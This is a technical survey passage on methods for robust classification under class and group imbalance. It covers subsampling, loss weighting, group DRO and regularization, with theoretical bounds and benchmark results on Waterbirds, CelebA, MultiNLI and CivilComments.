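In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) study how well any method can do with almost no assumptions about the shape of the data. They measure a method by its worst-case excess risk, where excess risk is the amount by which its test error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a lower worst-case excess risk.

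Their features are single numbers between 0 and 1. In the version with unequal classes, each class has a probability density whose slope never exceeds 1, and the test data are balanced. They prove that the worst-case excess risk of every method is at least

1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3)).

This bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. Even a researcher who knew the majority density exactly would need minority examples to find out where the minority density is higher.

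A simple procedure achieves the same rate by subsampling the majority class, dividing the interval into a number of bins proportional to n_min^(1/3), and predicting the more common label in each bin. Its excess risk is at most C / n_min^(1/3) for some constant C, so subsampling is optimal up to a constant factor. This result does not rule out a gain of up to G in effective sample size, because at this rate four times as much data would reduce the excess risk by only about 37%.

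Chatterji and colleagues also consider groups with different feature distributions but the same relation between features and label. The result then depends on the overlap τ of the two distributions, which is 0 when they share no feature values and 1 when they are identical. The lower bound is

1 / (200 × (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ)^(1/3)),

where n_maj is the number of majority examples. If τ is much smaller than n_min/n_maj, the minority examples again determine the rate and subsampling is optimal up to a constant. With more overlap, majority examples carry useful information about the minority, and the proof no longer shows that discarding them is harmless.

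When the features clearly represent a spurious attribute such as length, the groups overlap little. Short true statements then lie far from long true ones, and a method that learns each region separately can't use the long ones to classify the short ones. A linear probe uses the same w in every region, so majority statements help to estimate the directions that all groups share, which is why weighting can use them. How much the probe benefits depends on how well one linear boundary suits all the groups.

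The experiment in the same paper suggests that the number of minority examples also limits the accuracy of neural networks. Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures and trained networks with a weighted loss and early stopping. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points, while adding only cats produced little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original 5 to 1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs.

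### The best weight depends on the number of features

Stromberg and colleagues calculate how far the best weight exceeds the class ratio when the number of features d is smaller than the number of examples n but not negligible compared with it. They write δ for d/n.

The model has two Gaussian classes centered at μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. The length of μ is the signal strength s, and the minority and majority classes have shares π₊ and π₋. The probe minimizes squared error with no penalty term, weighting each minority example ρ times as much as a majority one. The results are exact in the limit where d and n grow together. They cover classes of unequal size but not spurious attributes.

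The usual weight is π₋/π₊. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the weight which makes the error rates of the two classes equal is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ/(2π₊ − δ).

The second term is the extra weight needed to compensate for overfitting. A heavy weight brings the probe's scores closer to their targets for minority training examples than for new minority examples. The training examples then have smaller residuals (the differences between target and score), so they affect the intercept less unless their weight is increased further.

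The formula requires δ < 2π₊. Multiplying both sides by n gives d < 2n₊, where n₊ is the number of minority examples. Subsampling keeps 2n₊ examples, so an equalizing weight exists only if the subsample has more examples than features. Otherwise the minority class has the higher error at every weight.

With the equalizing weight, both classes have the error rate

Q(s²√(1 − Δ) / √(Δ + s²)), where Δ = δ/(4π₊) + δ/(4π₋),

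and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Replacing δ by d/n turns Δ into d × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)/4, with n₋ the number of majority examples. This is the number of features divided by the effective sample size, since G = 2 here. The same error formula applies to subsampling if its 2n₊ examples take the place of the effective sample size. When Δ is close to zero the error is Q(s), the lowest that any classifier can achieve on both classes at once. It rises to 50% as Δ approaches 1.

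For a probe with 50 effective dimensions, 1,000 examples, a 10% minority and s = 2, δ is 0.05 and the equalizing weight is 9 + 8 × 0.05/0.15 ≈ 11.7. Overfitting reduces the average residual on training examples to 75% of its value on new examples for the minority, and to 97% for the majority. Correcting the usual weight of 9 for this difference gives 9 × 0.97/0.75, again about 11.7.

The effective sample size is 360, so Δ is 50/360 ≈ 0.14 and the worst-class error is about 3.4%. Subsampling keeps 200 examples, so Δ is 0.25 and the error is about 4.6%. The table adds other options and a smaller dataset of 300 examples, all calculated from Stromberg and colleagues' equations.

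| Method | Worst-class error, 1,000 examples | Worst-class error, 300 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 19.7% | 22.1% |
| Usual weight of 9 | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Equalizing weight (11.7 or 49) | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Subsampling | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| No balancing, intercept reset to zero | 2.8% | 4.2% |

With 1,000 examples, nearly all of the improvement comes from using weights, and correcting the weight from 9 to 11.7 adds only 0.2 percentage points. With 300 examples, subsampling leaves 60 examples for 50 dimensions and does slightly worse than no balancing. This drop is specific to fitting without a penalty, which becomes very unstable when there are barely more examples than features. The gap should be smaller if the probe is regularized.

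The equalizing weight for 300 examples is 49, and it leads to a higher worst-class error than the usual weight of 9. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the equalizing weight is best if a larger minority weight always lowers the minority error. That condition fails here because such a heavy weight makes the whole probe noisier. They note in their appendix that the best weight can be smaller than the equalizing one when the classes are far apart. When the separation s is very large, even no weighting does better, but with 1,000 examples this requires s above about 6.8, where both errors are below one in a billion.

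The last row of the table matters for how far these results carry over to spurious attributes. When only the classes are unequal, training without weights misplaces the intercept but finds a good direction for w. Moving the intercept then works better than weighting if the researcher can find the right position, for instance with balanced validation data. In *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) prove that when model complexity grows with the sample size, weighted and unweighted training perform identically on every metric asymptotically, once the decision threshold is shifted. They also find that weighting does better in some synthetic settings with models of limited complexity.

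Changing the threshold does not help with the 600 statements, because the correlation with length changes the direction of w. The equalizing weight of Stromberg and colleagues corrects an intercept, so it cannot be used to decide how much weight each of the four groups should get.

They tested the weight on real images by refitting the last layer of a ResNet-34 with squared error. Because most of the layer's features had almost no variance, they replaced d with an effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to capture 99% of the variance. One task was to recognize straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the pictures show it. The effective dimension for this task was 3, so the formula raises the usual weight of 3.8 to about 5.3 with 20 examples and leaves it almost unchanged with 1,000.

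With 20 examples, the larger weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual weight. The best weight fell as the sample grew, as the theory predicts, although the formula did not give its exact value. Even with 1,000 examples, the usual weight was not the best. Stromberg and colleagues attribute this to a small shift between validation and test data or to imperfect generalization.

The second task was to separate airplanes from trucks in CIFAR10, a dataset of small pictures, with 9% airplanes and an effective dimension of 2. The formula gives a weight of about 11 for 90 examples and 21 for 20 examples, compared with the usual weight of 10. It predicted the best weight fairly well, but a sample of 20 contains only one or two airplanes, and the results were very noisy. For deer and horses, with 17% deer and an effective dimension of 9, the theory predicts that no weight equalizes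 the two error rates at 20 examples, and they did not meet at any weight up to 60. The 99% cutoff is a rule of thumb, and a different cutoff would change the recommended weight.

### Lighter weights for a lower average loss

*Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that the usual weights already put too much emphasis on small groups. These weights make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the balanced loss, but they also increase the variance of the fitted model.

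They calculate the best compromise for a linear regression with two groups. The groups have the same slopes but different intercepts, a₁ and a₀, and the model can fit only one intercept. Let p be the share of the total weight that goes to group 1, p_tr its share of the training data and p_te its share of the test data. For large n, the share that minimizes the expected test loss is

p = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n(a₁ − a₀)² p_tr(1 − p_tr))

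and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best share always lies between the test share, which minimizes the bias, and the training share, which minimizes the variance. For a balanced test set, the minority therefore gets less weight than usual. The difference is largest when there are many features, few examples or a lot of noise. With equal group weights, the variance term is σ²(d + 1) divided by the effective sample size, so Holstege and colleagues and Stromberg and colleagues describe the same cost of unequal weights.

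With the numbers from the previous example (50 features, 1,000 examples, a 10% minority, σ² = 1 and intercepts that differ by 1), η is about 0.57. The minority should get 36% of the total weight instead of 50%, so each minority example should count about 5 times as much as a majority one. The usual ratio is 9, and Stromberg and colleagues' formula gives 11.7.

Most of this conflict comes from the objective. Holstege and colleagues minimize the average loss over a balanced test set, which can fall even when the minority's loss rises. In the example, lowering the ratio from 9 to 5 reduces the average excess loss (the loss beyond the unavoidable noise) from 0.39 to 0.36. The majority's excess loss falls from 0.39 to 0.21, while the minority's rises from 0.39 to 0.50. Minimizing the larger of the two losses in the same regression would require equal group weights and a ratio of 9. The further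 increase to 11.7 corrects for the overfitting of minority examples, which Holstege and colleagues' large-sample approximation leaves out.

In practice nobody knows the quantities in η, so Holstege and colleagues choose the weights with held-out data. Their algorithm fits the last layer with the current group weights, measures the loss on a validation set with the usual weights, adjusts the current weights to reduce that loss, and repeats. For subsampling, the algorithm adjusts the fraction of each group that it keeps, so the retained groups don't have to be equal in size.

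The study compared usual and optimized weights for five methods on three benchmarks, with five runs each. For MultiNLI, it used a two-class version with 50,000 training examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy for loss weighting and subsampling, where the optimized weights minimized the average loss.

| Benchmark | Loss weighting, usual | Loss weighting, optimized | Subsampling, usual | Subsampling, optimized |
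|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.6% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | 85.7% | 87.0% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| MultiNLI | 72.1% | 76.1% | 73.1% | 74.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, although the algorithm did not optimize for it. The exception was subsampling on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy fell by 4.3 points and the average over groups rose by 0.1. Across all five methods, the measure each method targeted improved in 12 of 15 comparisons at the 10% significance level and in 8 at the 5% level. The algorithm's version of group DRO, which minimizes the worst-group loss directly, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.3% to 88.5%.

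With the usual settings, loss weighting and subsampling were within 2 points of each other in worst-group accuracy on all three benchmarks, and subsampling was ahead on two. Loss weighting has about three times the effective sample size on these datasets, but this did not consistently improve its worst-group accuracy.

Optimizing the weights mattered more when data were scarce, up to a point. On CelebA, the gain for loss weighting was largest with about 10% of the data and smaller with 5%, probably because the validation set was then too small to choose the weights reliably. The optimized weights also made accuracy on Waterbirds less sensitive to the strength of the L1 penalty.

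## Controlled experiments on model size, training time and regularization

The max-margin theory describes linear classifiers after very long training. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested whether neural networks behave the same way by varying training time, regularization or model size while keeping most other things fixed. Nearly all of these experiments trained whole networks, so their results only partly apply to linear probes.

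### How the effect of weights fades during training

In 2018, Byrd and Lipton trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each from CIFAR10. They tried 17 weightings, from 256 times more weight on cats to 256 times more on dogs. For each weighting, they trained nine networks from different random starts for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. The classes were equal in size, so any shift in that number had to come from the weights.

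Early in training, the share of pictures labelled as dogs followed the weights, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test picture's label, while networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks for each weighting, which removes some random variation from the 82%. Even so, changing the weight by a factor of thousands seems to have mattered no more than changing the random start.

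The effect of the weights lasted long after the networks fitted all the training data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the models with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so they stop while the weights still affect the model.

Byrd and Lipton then added different kinds of regularization. An L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 preserved part of the effect of the loss weights, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not. This fits the max-margin explanation, since an L2 penalty keeps a network's parameters small and dropout does not. A residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network, still responded to the loss weights after 1,000 epochs, but not once they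 removed batch normalization. This is harder to explain, because the parameters in the final layer of such networks had grown large anyway, and Byrd and Lipton did not settle on a mechanism.

Two further tests ruled out simple objections. If cats and dogs are perfectly distinguishable, a good classifier has no trade-off for the weights to influence, so Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. They also unbalanced the training set by discarding part of one class. The networks then predicted the larger class more often, and weights that should have compensated for the imbalance did not.

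Later work confirmed that the weights' effect fades, but only with losses such as cross-entropy. In 2021, Wang and colleagues found that raising the usual weights to the power of 1.5 improved the same network's accuracy with their polynomial loss but made little difference with cross-entropy.

### Regularization and balancing work only together

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested regularization on data with spurious attributes. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, using either ERM or group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group. They trained each model in up to three ways. Standard training lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. Strong regularization raised the L2 coefficient from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one epoch for the image networks and three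 for BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test data.

| Training | Benchmark | ERM, training data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
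| Strong L2 | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. This is because when every training example has a loss close to zero, the average loss, any weighted average and the loss of the worst group are all close to zero too, so the choice of objective has almost no influence. The gap between 100% accuracy in training and 41% in testing is then a failure to generalize, which does not show up in the training losses, however they are weighted. Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO gained 17 points there, perhaps because the group weights had already shaped the network before its losses approached zero.

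Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy. Under ERM on Waterbirds, the strong L2 penalty cut it from 60% to 21%, and early stopping cut it to 7%. A model that cannot fit every example must get some wrong, and under ERM these errors fall on the minority groups because they contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this, and with regularization its worst-group training accuracy roughly predicted its worst-group test accuracy. Its average test accuracy was at most about 3 points lower than that of ERM with the same regularization.

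In the L2 comparison, Sagawa and colleagues changed both the penalty and the learning rate, which they had to lower by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA to keep training stable. On MultiNLI, only early stopping worked, as L2 coefficients from 0.01 to 10 gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than that of the unpenalized BERT.

Even a strong penalty left some groups more overfitted than others. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss in group DRO, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so group DRO gives them more weight than it would based on training loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds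 and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

The 2019 study tested balanced sampling only with regularization and stopping time tuned on validation data. Balanced sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, far above tuned ERM (63.7% and 47.8%) and a little below tuned group DRO (91.4% and 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and well below group DRO's 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal weights overemphasize the rarest group.

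For a linear probe, this gap between group DRO and weighting depends on the choice of weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as a probe's is, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some set of group weights, though these need not be the inverse group sizes. The proof does not apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex, and they give a non-convex example in which no weights work.

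### Larger models help after subsampling and hurt after weighting

The next year, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size directly. On CelebA, they trained ten-layer residual networks with widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they multiplied the features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 by a random matrix, set negative results to zero, and fitted a logistic regression to the m outputs, varying m from 1 to 10,000. The table shows worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

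| Method and model size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, any size | above 50% | about 44% |
| Loss weighting, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Loss weighting, models with zero training error | above 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Subsampling, large model | 15.1% | – |

With loss weighting, the models with the lowest worst-group error were too small to fit the training data. The best CelebA network had width 1 and 12.4% error on its worst training group, and the best Waterbirds model used 90 random features. Larger weighted models had lower average error but much higher worst-group error. After subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on both datasets.

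The 15.1% and 25.6% compare each method at its best size, where the two models had almost the same average error (11.1% and 11.3%). At equal size the difference is far larger, 15.1% against more than 60%. Training time also differed on CelebA, where the subsampled networks made 500 passes over 3.4% of the data and the weighted networks made 50 passes over all of it. The subsampled networks therefore made only about a third as many updates, but they trained on each example ten times as often. Training time does not confound the Waterbirds comparison, because the solver ran until it converged.

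Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data. Each of 3,000 examples had 100 core features, centred at the label (+1 or −1) with variance 100, and 100 spurious features, centred at the attribute with variance 1. The attribute matched the label in 90% of the examples. The average of the 100 core features equals the label plus noise of variance 1, so a classifier using only the core features is wrong at least 16% of the time. A classifier can infer the attribute almost perfectly from the spurious features.

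They fitted weighted logistic regressions on random projections of these data, as on Waterbirds. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When they centred the spurious features at zero, which made them uninformative, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. The same happened when they instead made the groups equal in size. Increasing model size therefore raised worst-group error only when the groups were unequal in size and the spurious features were informative enough.

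### How a large model memorizes the minority

To explain the pattern, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simpler linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features unrelated to the label. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. A classifier can then raise one example's margin, almost without changing its other predictions, by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weight vector w. They call this memorizing the example. If the noise vector has squared length σ², raising the margin by c adds c²/σ² to ‖w‖².

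The max-margin classifier is the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it tends to memorize as few examples as possible. With the 3,000 examples above, this favors the spurious feature over the core feature. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature must memorize the 300 minority examples, compared with about 480 for the core feature, the 16% that noise has pushed to the wrong side.

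Subsampling keeps 150 examples from each group, 600 in total. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature still has to memorize 300 of them, but one that relies on the core feature now has to memorize only about 95, so the preference shifts to the core feature. Loss weighting leaves the counts at 300 for the spurious feature and 480 for the core feature, because it changes neither the margin that each example needs nor the length of w. These counts are only a rough guide, because the actual classifier mixes both features and also has to raise the margins of correctly classified examples that are too close to the boundary.

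Under loss weighting, minority examples carry half the total weight. A small model cannot memorize them, so relying on the spurious feature leads to a high training loss. A larger model can memorize them, so it can rely on the spurious feature and still reach a low loss. In subsampled data, the attribute no longer predicts the label, and extra capacity helps as it usually does with average error.

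The theorem behind this account assumes much more extreme data than the simulation uses: at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, at least 100 minority examples, and a very precise spurious feature. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features and with unlimited data, a weighted classifier has an error below one quarter. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that a model may rely on a spurious feature for other reasons, for instance because the core feature requires a more complex function.

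Later studies support the role of memorization. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares ordinary training on a similar artificial dataset with and without features unique to each example. Without these features, the model first learned the spurious feature, then had to shift to the core feature to fit the minority examples, and generalized well. With them, it memorized the minority examples, and nothing further in training pushed it to learn the core feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a small set of neurons in trained networks that strongly affected training accuracy on minority examples but hardly affected it on majority ones.

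*Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves a stronger result. In some simple settings, no learning rule that fits all the training data with even a small margin can produce an invariant classifier, roughly one that performs equally well across environments. The proof covers more than the max-margin classifier, so a different loss would not help in those settings. This does not contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues found with polynomial losses, because a classifier can become more accurate on a balanced test set without becoming invariant.

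### Model size without loss weights

The harm from size is specific to weighted training. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ERM on networks of many sizes and found that larger ones never did clearly worse on the worst group. This agrees with the 2020 results, in which ERM was poor at every size. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made no difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) similarly found that larger models generally helped when combined with suitable pretraining and class balancing, though size could still hurt in some cases.

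Theoretical results on model size are mixed. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied regression on random nonlinear features, with two groups in which the same inputs lead to different outputs. They found that extra features generally lowered the minority's error or kept it stable, and proved that subsampling the majority lowers the minority's error when the model has more features than examples. But in plain linear regression on the original inputs, extra features raised the minority's error when the data contained little noise. They discounted that model as a poor description of deep networks. A probe resembles both models in part, because it is linear in its features but the features are nonlinear functions of the input.

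### What carries over to frozen features

Widening a whole network changes both its internal features and its final layer, so the CelebA experiment cannot show which caused the high worst-group error. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, traced much of the problem to the final layer. They trained large networks with ERM, froze the features, and either refitted the final layer on subsampled data or changed the decision threshold according to the attribute. With either correction, larger networks could do better on the worst group. A biased network's features can therefore still contain the core information that a probe needs.

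The Waterbirds experiment is the closest to probing, since Sagawa and colleagues fitted only a logistic regression on frozen features. They also used it to test the L2 penalty separately, varying the coefficient λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 with 10,000 random features. Subsampled models had reasonable worst-group error at most settings. Weighted models did only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data, which raised their average error. With λ = 10, larger weighted models seemed to do better than small ones on Waterbirds and the artificial data. On CelebA, they trained a whole network with penalties no higher than 0.1, and the best weighted model was still a small one.

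These coefficients refer to a penalty of λ‖w‖²/2 added to the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues used scikit-learn, where the corresponding setting is C = 1/(nλ) for n examples. The library's default of C = 1 gives λ ≈ 0.0017 for the 600 statements, 60 times weaker than the λ = 0.1 they describe as strong. The same λ also has a weaker effect on features with larger values, so reusing a coefficient from one layer on another requires checking the scale of the features.

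Memorizing examples may also be harder with real features than with the artificial ones. The noise in the artificial data had a fixed total variance spread over many directions, whereas most of the variance in a network's final layer often lies in a few directions. If an example's features vary little outside those directions, σ² is small and memorizing the example requires a much longer w. A mild penalty or a short training run might then be enough to prevent memorization. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

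Using random projections or training the whole network makes it easy to fit every training example. This is often harder with frozen features, and Stromberg and colleagues note that the data for refitting a last layer are frequently not separable. When they are not, the finding that reweighting fails at zero training error does not apply. A researcher can test for separability by fitting the last layer with almost no regularization and seeing whether it classifies every training example correctly.

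## Benchmark comparisons that train the whole network

The controlled experiments show why a method can fail, but not how well each method does after careful tuning. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on the four standard benchmarks, giving each the same tuning budget. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay (which acts much like an L2 penalty), and trained a model five times with each combination. They picked the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even the methods that trained without group labels needed them for this choice.

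The comparison included ERM, group DRO, four kinds of balancing and Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains a model briefly, assumes that the examples the model misclassifies are mostly from minority groups, and trains a second model with extra copies of those examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
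| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling and group-balanced sampling differ by only 0.4 points on average. Group DRO has the highest average because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as group-balanced sampling and slightly less than group subsampling (82.2%).

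MultiNLI also shows how large a difference chance can produce. Its classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs and should perform like ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. Gaps of two or three points in this table may therefore reflect only random settings and random starts. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found few significant differences. Among the methods that train with group labels, they found one only for group DRO on MultiNLI, and among the others only for class subsampling on CivilComments.

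### What happens without regularization or group labels

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection under two restrictions. In one, they considered only models with weak regularization (a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping). In the other, they chose models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows how many points worst-group accuracy fell under each restriction, averaged over the four datasets.

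| Method | Cost of weak regularization | Cost of selection without group labels | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4 | 15.6 | 39 |
| JTT | 9.9 | 19.7 | 74 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 6.5 | 13.1 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 8.5 | 24.4 | 19 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 12.0 | 17.2 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 1.5 | 10.4 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 10.3 | 14.9 | 39 |

With weak regularization, group-balanced sampling scored 11 points lower than group subsampling, although the two were level after full tuning. The max-margin theory predicts this pattern for separable data. The best settings on Waterbirds also fit this pattern. Balanced sampling worked best with a weight decay of 1 and 3 epochs, while subsampling worked best with a weight decay of 0.01 and 175 epochs. Idrissi and colleagues saw the same difference in a linear classifier trained on an artificial task with 1,200 noise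 features. Both methods solved the task, but balanced sampling did so only when training stopped early.

Choosing models without group labels lowered every method's score by at least 10 points. Using group labels in training raised the score of balanced sampling by only 2.2 points over its class-balanced version. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

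Time per epoch overstates how much training time subsampling saves, because an epoch on a subsample covers fewer examples. On CelebA, the best subsampled run processed about 45,000 images and the best balanced-sampling run about a million. On Waterbirds, the subsampled run processed about 39,000 images and the balanced one 14,000, because it stopped early. Training a linear probe takes negligible time with either method.

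How closely early-stopped balanced sampling resembles subsampling depends on how much of the majority it covers. After k draws from a group of N examples, training has covered on average

N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

different ones. Idrissi and colleagues report that the best CelebA model stopped after 3 epochs and had covered 44% of the majority examples. With four equally likely groups, however, 44% corresponds to one epoch. Three epochs would cover about 83%, and their appendix lists 6.2 epochs for the best run, which would cover about 97%. On the other three benchmarks, the best runs covered between 64% and 74% of the largest group, while group subsampling keeps 2% to 9% of it. The resemblance is therefore loose, and the small learning rates and strong weight decay of the best runs probably matter as much as the number of majority examples covered.

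### Why group DRO won on MultiNLI and class subsampling failed

On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Group balancing gives half of the total weight to the few sentence pairs that contain a negation word, and group subsampling discards most of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that such strong rebalancing does more harm than good when the correlation is mild, whereas group DRO can use less extreme weights. They did not test this directly, but Sagawa and colleagues had already found an even larger gap between group DRO and balanced sampling on MultiNLI.

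Class subsampling had the lowest average and scored 10 points below ERM on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it because random removal can nearly wipe out a small group. This explanation fits Waterbirds, where the scarce landbirds on water belong to the larger class. It fits CivilComments less well. The smallest group there, toxic comments that mention no identity, belongs to the smaller class, so class subsampling keeps all 12,731 of them. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity fall from 90,337 to about 11,600, which is still a large group.

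### Class balancing can collapse late in training

LaBonte and colleagues judged class subsampling more favorably and the alternatives less favorably. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a newer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They used standard settings rather than tuning each method, and trained until the loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

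With class-balanced sampling or class weighting, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the most unequal classes (5.7 to 1 and 7.8 to 1), and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues found the same drop on CelebA with two other families of image networks. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, reports a similar drop when balancing groups instead of classes.

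LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class. Over 20 epochs of class-balanced sampling, each picture of a blond man in CelebA appears about 67 times, compared with 20 times without balancing. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because each of these pictures appeared about 180 times in the best group-balanced run by Idrissi and colleagues, and worst-group accuracy was still 84.3%. That run used a different optimizer, a much higher weight decay and early stopping. The max-margin theory would also predict a return to the level of unbalanced training, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

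Class subsampling was the best method on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, but by far the worst on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues therefore recommend it only when the larger class does not contain a small minority group. Checking this condition requires at least a rough idea of the group sizes.

The proposed remedy, mixture balancing, discards part of the larger class and then uses class-balanced sampling on the rest. On CivilComments, the best mixture kept three non-toxic comments for every toxic one, so training drew each toxic comment three times as often as a non-toxic one instead of nearly eight times. On Waterbirds, a 2 to 1 mixture kept about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 under full class subsampling. Mixture balancing reached 77.6% on CivilComments and 81.1% on Waterbirds, beating all three standard class-balancing methods, although class-balanced sampling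 was close on Waterbirds at 79.9%. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling. Sampling the classes at a 2 to 1 or 3 to 1 ratio without discarding anything worked less well because it left part of the class imbalance in place.

### More algorithms and more datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained three times with the best one. In their main comparison, no algorithm had group labels for training or validation, so methods that normally balance groups, including group DRO, balanced classes instead.

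The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the algorithms. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) and classifier retraining (CRT) both train a network normally and then refit only its last layer on balanced data. DFR uses held-out data for this step, while CRT uses class-balanced sampling. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays in which 90% of the images belong to one class. The CivilComments figures are for the version with separate identity categories.

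| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| Class weighting | 71.9 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 63.6 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
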